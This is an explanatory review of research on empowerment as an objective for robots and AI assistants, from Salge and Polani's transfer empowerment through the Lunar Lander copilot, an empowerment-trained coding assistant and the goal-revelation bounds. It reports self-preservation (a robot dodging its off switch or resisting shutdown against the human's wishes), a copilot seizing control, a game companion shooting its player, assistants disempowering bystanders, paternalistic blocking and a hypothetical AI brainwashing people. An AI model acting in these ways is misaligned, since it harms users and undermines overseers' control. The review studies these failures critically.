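Maintaining human empowerment differs from simply minimising harm. In Quanta Magazine's interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge recalled an Asimov book in which robots put people into safe containers. A person in a container is safe but can do very little, so a robot that maintained human empowerment would have a reason to leave the person free. Salge also said that a human who stands next to the laser is implying "I want to cross this now". The calculation doesn't include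 that wish, so the robot would block the beam even for someone who didn't intend to cross.

### Transfer empowerment and the direction of control

Neither of these quantities reliably keeps the robot near the human, so Salge and Polani added transfer empowerment. They computed it for the same scene with the safety shutdown, measuring how much the human's movements could influence the robot's position. It was slightly higher in a ring around the human at the shutdown distance, where the human can step forward to stop the robot or step back to leave it free. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring, because the robot loses control over its position as the human gains it.

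In a variant of this scene, the robot copies the human's movements whenever it has a clear line of sight. Transfer empowerment is then high wherever the robot can see the human without being shut down. Salge and Polani use the term "operational proximity" for the human's ability to affect the robot, whether or not the two are physically close. The robot can increase operational proximity by responding more reliably to the human's actions.

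Salge and Polani programmed the copying themselves, so the simulation shows where a responsive robot should stand, but not that a robot would learn to respond. A robot can also respond reliably without obeying. Suppose a person has four gestures and the robot answers each with a different movement. Transfer empowerment is 2 bits whichever movement goes with which gesture, even if the robot always goes left when the person points right. Salge and Polani accept this, and expect people to learn the robot's responses and use them as a simple command language.

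The channel could also run from the robot's actions to the human's sensors, and this too would keep the robot nearby. Salge and Polani advise against it because control over a shared variable is limited. If one agent fully controls a door, the other has no control over it. A robot that maximised its influence over what the human senses would therefore have an incentive to take control away from the human. The robot can also improve its own responses, and people should not have to adjust theirs to suit it.

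Human-to-robot transfer empowerment partly offsets the robot's tendency to avoid shutdown, because it draws the robot to places where the human can stop it. But it rewards the human's ability to stop the robot, not the act of stopping it. Once the robot is permanently off, its sensors register nothing, so transfer empowerment is also zero. Similarly, in the paper's cliff example, an agent may prefer a place where it could jump, but never jump. A robot that maximised transfer empowerment would keep its off switch within the human's reach, but would score higher by dodging when the human moved to press it.

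### A companion that combines the quantities

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had already combined three such quantities in a computer-controlled companion for a simple dungeon game. The companion chose the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

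The transfer term ran from the companion's actions to the player's sensors, the direction Salge and Polani later advised against. With a horizon of two moves, the companion killed an enemy that was about to shoot the player. It preferred positions diagonal to the player, where it would not block the way. It also followed the player through a narrow corridor, although maximizing only its own empowerment would have kept it in the open room.

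Early versions of the companion treated all of the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so they kept out of the player's line of fire. Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this with a "trust" assumption, under which the companion predicts that the player won't take any action that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. A similar assumption might stop a robot from avoiding people who can switch it off, but only because the robot would predict that they never will.

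The companion also ignored injuries that would not kill the player within its short horizon. Salge told Quanta Magazine that it sometimes even shot the player, because this made no difference to its score. The researchers therefore changed its model so that a character's actions fail more often as its health declines, which means every wound immediately reduces empowerment. At half health, for example, an action has no effect half of the time.

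In the hardest scenario, enemies threatened both the player and the companion. If the attack would hurt the player but not kill them, the companion first escaped from its own attacker and let the player take a hit. It then killed the player's attacker, and then its own. If the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. Salge and Polani acknowledge that saving itself first breaks the strict order of Asimov's laws, but argue that a player might gladly lose a little health to keep a companion.

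Guckelsberger and colleagues judged the companion by observing it in scenarios they had designed, and found the weights by experimenting with the same scenarios. They did not test whether the companion helped human players, though later researchers ran such tests with other assistants.

### Ranking, weighting and a longer horizon

Asimov's laws suggest a strict ranking, in which the robot would consider the other two quantities only when its options were tied on human empowerment. But almost every action changes human empowerment at least slightly, so ties would be rare and the other quantities would almost never affect the robot's choice. Salge and Polani illustrate the problem with a strict ranking using a thought experiment in which a robot must either scratch one person or allow every robot on Earth to be destroyed. The First Law would require it to allow the destruction.

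A weighted sum allows trade-offs, but the weights seem arbitrary. Suppose a move takes 1 bit of empowerment from the player, saves the companion 4 bits and leaves transfer empowerment unchanged. With Guckelsberger and colleagues' weights of 0.5 for the player and 0.2 for the companion, the total changes by −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, so the companion makes the move. With weights of 0.6 and 0.1, the total changes by −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so it doesn't. A robot with finer sensors or more motors can also have more bits to lose, so upgrading its hardware could make its own survival count for more against the human's options.

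Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone might suffice if the horizon were long enough. People build robots to extend their own options. A robot that looked far ahead would keep itself working so that it could protect people later, and would respond to people because this extends the effects of their actions. Robot empowerment and transfer empowerment would then be short-term substitutes for foresight the robot does not yet have. A long horizon would also settle the trade-off in the thought experiment, because the robot would accept the scratch so that the surviving robots could prevent many worse injuries.

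This conjecture is a case of instrumental convergence, because the robot would preserve itself as a means to another goal. Leaving self-preservation out of the objective would therefore make it conditional rather than remove it. A robot that protected itself only for the human's sake would have no reason to resist shutdown if a better robot was about to replace it, but it would have a reason if it predicted that shutdown would reduce the human's options, even if the human disagreed. By similar reasoning, it might injure someone, as the scratch shows.

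Salge and Polani did not test the conjecture in a simulation. A longer horizon could also hide important differences, as in the ten-by-ten maze, where empowerment over 100 steps was the same in every cell. In such a world, the robot would detect only losses that the human could not undo within the horizon.

### The limits they admit

In practice, the horizon has to be short. Over a few steps, a robot might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit. It would not account for the benefit of an environmental law, which restricts what people can do now to prevent damage later. Salge and Polani therefore consider human empowerment best suited to avoiding obstruction and immediate harm. Salge told Quanta Magazine that they had not yet put the combined system on a real robot because it is hard to compute the channel capacities of a robot and a human far ahead in a rich environment.

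The robot also needs to recognise the human and model what the human can do and sense. The sensors in this model determine what the robot protects. If the modelled human senses only position, the robot will preserve freedom of movement but ignore, for example, whether the human can still see the view. The choice of sensors also affects transfer empowerment. If the human and the robot could both sense everything, human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment would be identical. Salge and Polani treat them as separate quantities because they expect one bit of human empowerment to be worth more than one bit of transfer empowerment.

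Salge and Polani's calculation is open-loop, so it cannot properly represent an agent that reacts to another within the horizon, even though such reactions make transfer empowerment high. They returned to this problem with Stas Tiomkin in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, which develops a version of empowerment that accounts for feedback.

Salge and Polani treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main task, which someone else has to specify. They do not claim that the three quantities form a complete ethics for robots.

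## Assistants that raise a human's empowerment: results and objections

Salge and Polani had computed human empowerment only for simulated people. In *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), Polani and researchers at UC Berkeley and Microsoft ran the first test with real people (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020). They wanted an alternative to goal inference, in which an assistant first uses a person's behaviour to estimate what they want. Goal inference can fail if people act in ways the assistant's model doesn't expect, or if their real goal isn't among the candidates it considers.

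Their assistant learns by trial and error to maximise a reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers whatever doesn't depend on the human's goal, such as avoiding collisions. E_human is the human's empowerment in the current state, and c is its weight.

Du and colleagues first tried this on a grid with a simulated human who always heads straight for a goal square. In one scenario, heavy blocks surround the human on all four sides. The assistant can move blocks but can't see where the goal is. Each method had 100 trials:

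| Assistant | Human reached the goal | Average steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, one correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Human empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The simulated human then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new clues, so nothing changed for the rest of the trial. A real person would probably point or complain, so the test may exaggerate this weakness. The weakness was also much smaller when the human started in a corner behind two blocks, where the same two versions of goal inference succeeded in 90% and 92% of trials. Du and colleagues note that an empowerment-maximising assistant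 would move the block off the goal, and they suggest combining goal inference with empowerment.

### A copilot for a difficult game

Existing ways to estimate empowerment were too slow for an assistant that learns alongside a person, so Du and colleagues used a faster proxy. They simulated a few random action sequences from the current state and computed the variance of the end states.

Variance can rank states differently from empowerment. A choice between two points 20 metres apart has a variance of 100 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while a choice among 21 points spaced evenly over the same stretch has a variance of about 37 and an empowerment of 4.39 bits. Variance also includes variation due to chance, so it is a reliable proxy only if noise is low and similar in every state. On the grid, 99% to 100% of trials using variance succeeded, but they took more steps than trials using empowerment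 itself.

The test with people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player had a copilot, a neural network that could replace the player's command if it rated another as much better. The copilot earned a reward for landing in the right place but couldn't see the flags, so it could infer the place only from the player's last 20 commands. One version also received the proxy, computed from 10 random simulated flights, as a bonus.

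Twenty people played 50 rounds with the empowerment bonus and 50 without it, not knowing how the two versions differed. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it, a highly significant difference. The bonus also helped a simulated pilot that gave the wrong command 30% of the time, raising its success rate from 8.5% to 30.7%. It did not help another simulated pilot that tended to repeat its previous command.

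Players rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they asked (p = 0.175). Players found that the empowerment copilot made parts of the game easier. Their comments suggest that it steadied the lander but left them less control over the side thrusters.

When the weight c on the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which made landing impossible. Hovering earned a larger bonus because a lander can reach more places from the air than from the ground. The bonus depends only on where the lander could go from its current state, regardless of who is steering, so it rewards a craft that is easy to steer but doesn't penalize the copilot for taking the controls from the player.

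### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often guess too far ahead, and the programmer then has to find and fix the mistakes. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

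Their method cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable the actual continuation is, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). It selects the largest number of tokens, i, for which

−log2 p(next i tokens | text so far) < η

and trains the assistant to write those tokens and no more. With the threshold η at 0.32, the selected text must have a probability above 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.85, but all four have only 0.25, so the assistant learns to write three and leave the fourth to the programmer. The method needs no ratings from people and no tests of whether the code works.

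In simulations on 554 competition problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B assisted a larger language model that played the programmer. The pair solved 17.6% of the problems when the assistant had received this training. With the best other version of the assistant, which had learned to suggest the next 20 tokens regardless of how predictable they were, the pair solved 7.0%.

Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on a Python problem alone for up to 25 minutes, then for up to 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the model without that training, with its suggestions capped at 20 tokens. Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy the trained assistant more in practice (p = 0.015). It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted 8.08% of them, compared with 6.18% for the other assistant.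 They later deleted less of the accepted text. These results don't establish that people solved the problem faster or wrote better programs.

Ellis and colleagues chose a threshold of 4 for the study after a pilot. This lets through text with a probability as low as about 6%, so the people in the study used a much less cautious assistant than the simulated programmer did.

Several steps separate the rule from channel capacity. Ellis and colleagues start from "effective empowerment", the mutual information between a person's next action and the later text, given how the person actually behaves. This quantity omits the maximum over possible behaviour, so it would be low for someone who nearly always leaves a working light switch up. They then replace it with an upper bound, the entropy of the next token. Finally, they estimate that entropy from a single sample, using a language model's probabilities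 in place of the person's.

Channel capacity itself would be of little use here. A programmer can type any token at any point, so the capacity over a fixed number of tokens is the same in routine code as at a major design decision. The rule instead detects what is hard to predict, which may not be what matters. A variable's name can be hard to predict but unimportant, while a model may assign high probability to "<" where the programmer needs "<=". None of the comparison assistants used a confidence threshold. The results therefore support stopping when the next step is uncertain, but not the claim that empowerment theory explains why this works.

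### Loss of options for bystanders

An assistant that gives its user more options may take options away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using five-by-five grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. The user and the bystander each walked to their own goals, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The researchers added up the bystander's three-step effective empowerment over each run and counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

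They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind with two objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
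| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Rates ranged from 27% to 96% overall, but the highest for an empowerment-maximising assistant was 56%. The two objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so an assistant using it may have had less reason to freeze anyone.

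In one layout, an empowerment-maximising assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant learned to leave the box in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. This change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Weighting the two equally was also arbitrary, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them could do.

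### Whether empowerment could replace human values

Jacob Cannell makes a much more ambitious case for human empowerment in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. It applies instrumental convergence to people, arguing that health, knowledge, wealth and influence will almost always help them in the long run, whatever they ultimately want. An AI that secured these means for people would therefore help them achieve their long-run goals without a detailed model of their values.

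Cannell expects any advanced AI to model both itself and other agents. If so, a selfish AI and an altruistic one might differ only in whose empowerment they maximise. He concedes that both would begin by gaining power for themselves, so people could not tell them apart by their early words or actions.

Cannell also argues that channel capacity can overstate an agent's power. Some short sequence of keystrokes would give anyone with an internet connection control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts that money as within reach, although nobody can work out the keystrokes. He thinks a practical version would have to count only outcomes the agent could realistically find a way to bring about.

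Charlie Steiner, a commenter, objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that a long horizon favours saving. He suggested making the AI discount the future as people do, or using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. The second suggestion would still require the AI to learn some human values, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

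People also give up options on purpose when they commit to something. Another commenter mentioned tourists in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree, and cited the hovering copilot as experimental evidence. Cannell replied that Lunar Lander is too short to be a fair test, and that an AI that looked years ahead would land if fuel were limited and crashes were fatal. He added that many apparent sacrifices exchange one kind of empowerment for another, as when a trip costs money but brings friendships and knowledge. His reply about the game is plausible, but it relies on a horizon far longer than anyone can compute for a human life.

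A short planning horizon can make an assistant paternalistic. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to maximise another agent's choices in a maze. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it stepped aside and let the agent go down a tunnel to a large reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the way because the tunnel itself offered few options.

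A further objection was that people want fun, and want to avoid suffering, for their own sake. An AI that valued only empowerment would then have different goals for people than they have for themselves. Cannell answered that evolution produced drives such as curiosity and fun because they tend to increase empowerment, so most of them would survive. He had also argued that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change anyway. The critic replied that those values determine what kind of future people end up with.

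The same critic asked how the formula would distinguish between an AI that spends Monday gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday and one that spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, and therefore better at gathering resources from Tuesday on. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would find it more effective to create the wealth itself. This reply counts against brainwashing only because it is inefficient, not because it is wrong. His post also accepts that the AI would eventually want to change some aspects of people's minds, though he thinks such changes would probably be in their long-term interest.

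The original definition of empowerment does not protect people's values, because it leaves out whatever controls the body. If an AI replaced all of a person's goals but left what they could do and sense unchanged, their empowerment would stay the same.

### Influence that serves no goal

Even if a person's goals stay the same, higher empowerment may not help the person achieve them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this by relating empowerment to "goal revelation". This is the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. They establish a chain of bounds:

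floor set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions to events ≤ empowerment

A goal can affect events only through the person's actions, so events can't carry more information about the goal than the actions convey. That amount can't exceed empowerment, which is the maximum over all possible behaviour. If people usually achieve the goal they pursue, an observer can often guess the goal from what they achieved, so reliable success guarantees that events carry some minimum amount of information about the goal. This guarantee assumes that all the candidate goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies two of them.

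None of the bounds works in reverse. In an example from the paper, a person in a hall wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps. There are also seven switches, which matter to none of the four goals. The robot can make either the switches or the doors respond to the person:

| | Switches work, doors don't | Doors work, switches don't |
|---|---|---|
| Possible courses of events | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 4 rooms × 3 entry times + staying out = 13 |
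| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Rooms the person can enter | None | All four |

At each step, the person can flip one of the seven switches or wait, which makes eight choices. A robot that maximised human empowerment would choose the switches, and the person could never enter a room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version of empowerment that counts whole paths, but the original version has the same problem. After three steps, the switches can be in 64 arrangements (6 bits), while the person can be in only five places (2.32 bits). More switches or more steps would increase the difference.

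Goal revelation would also be a poor objective. Suppose a person has two possible goals and achieves whichever one they pursue 90% of the time. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing either goal produces the other, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, even though the person now never gets what they want. Transfer empowerment has the same flaw.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only measures of goal attainment can guarantee that people keep useful power. They use one that Heitzig developed with Ram Potham. For each candidate goal g, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that the person would achieve g if they tried. It then combines these probabilities:

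individual power = log2 of the sum of C(g)^ζ over all candidate goals

An exponent ζ above 1 gives more weight to reliable success. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person is certain to achieve give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0. In the rooms example, working doors give 2 bits, and working switches give minus infinity because every probability is zero. Like POWER, the measure covers many possible goals, but it uses a model of how the person would actually behave, while POWER assumes perfect choices.

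With this approach, the robot doesn't have to guess which goal the person has, but somebody must supply the list of possible goals. The robot ignores any goal missing from the list, and goal inference had a similar problem on Du and colleagues' grid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of goals. They don't claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself.

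They also compared the measures in 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and the controls were never scrambled. Even so, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8% of environments.

For systems already in use, they propose a check based on interaction logs. It needs the rate at which users achieve the goal they are pursuing, p, and the rate at which they would achieve it by chance, q. Goal revelation is then at least

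p log2(p/q) + (1 − p) log2[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

With p at 90% and q at 25%, this gives 1.37 bits. It would still give 0.42 bits if users never achieved their goals, because consistent failure is also informative. Anyone using the check must therefore confirm that p is above q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it only for monitoring, because developers could no longer trust the score if they rewarded a system for it.
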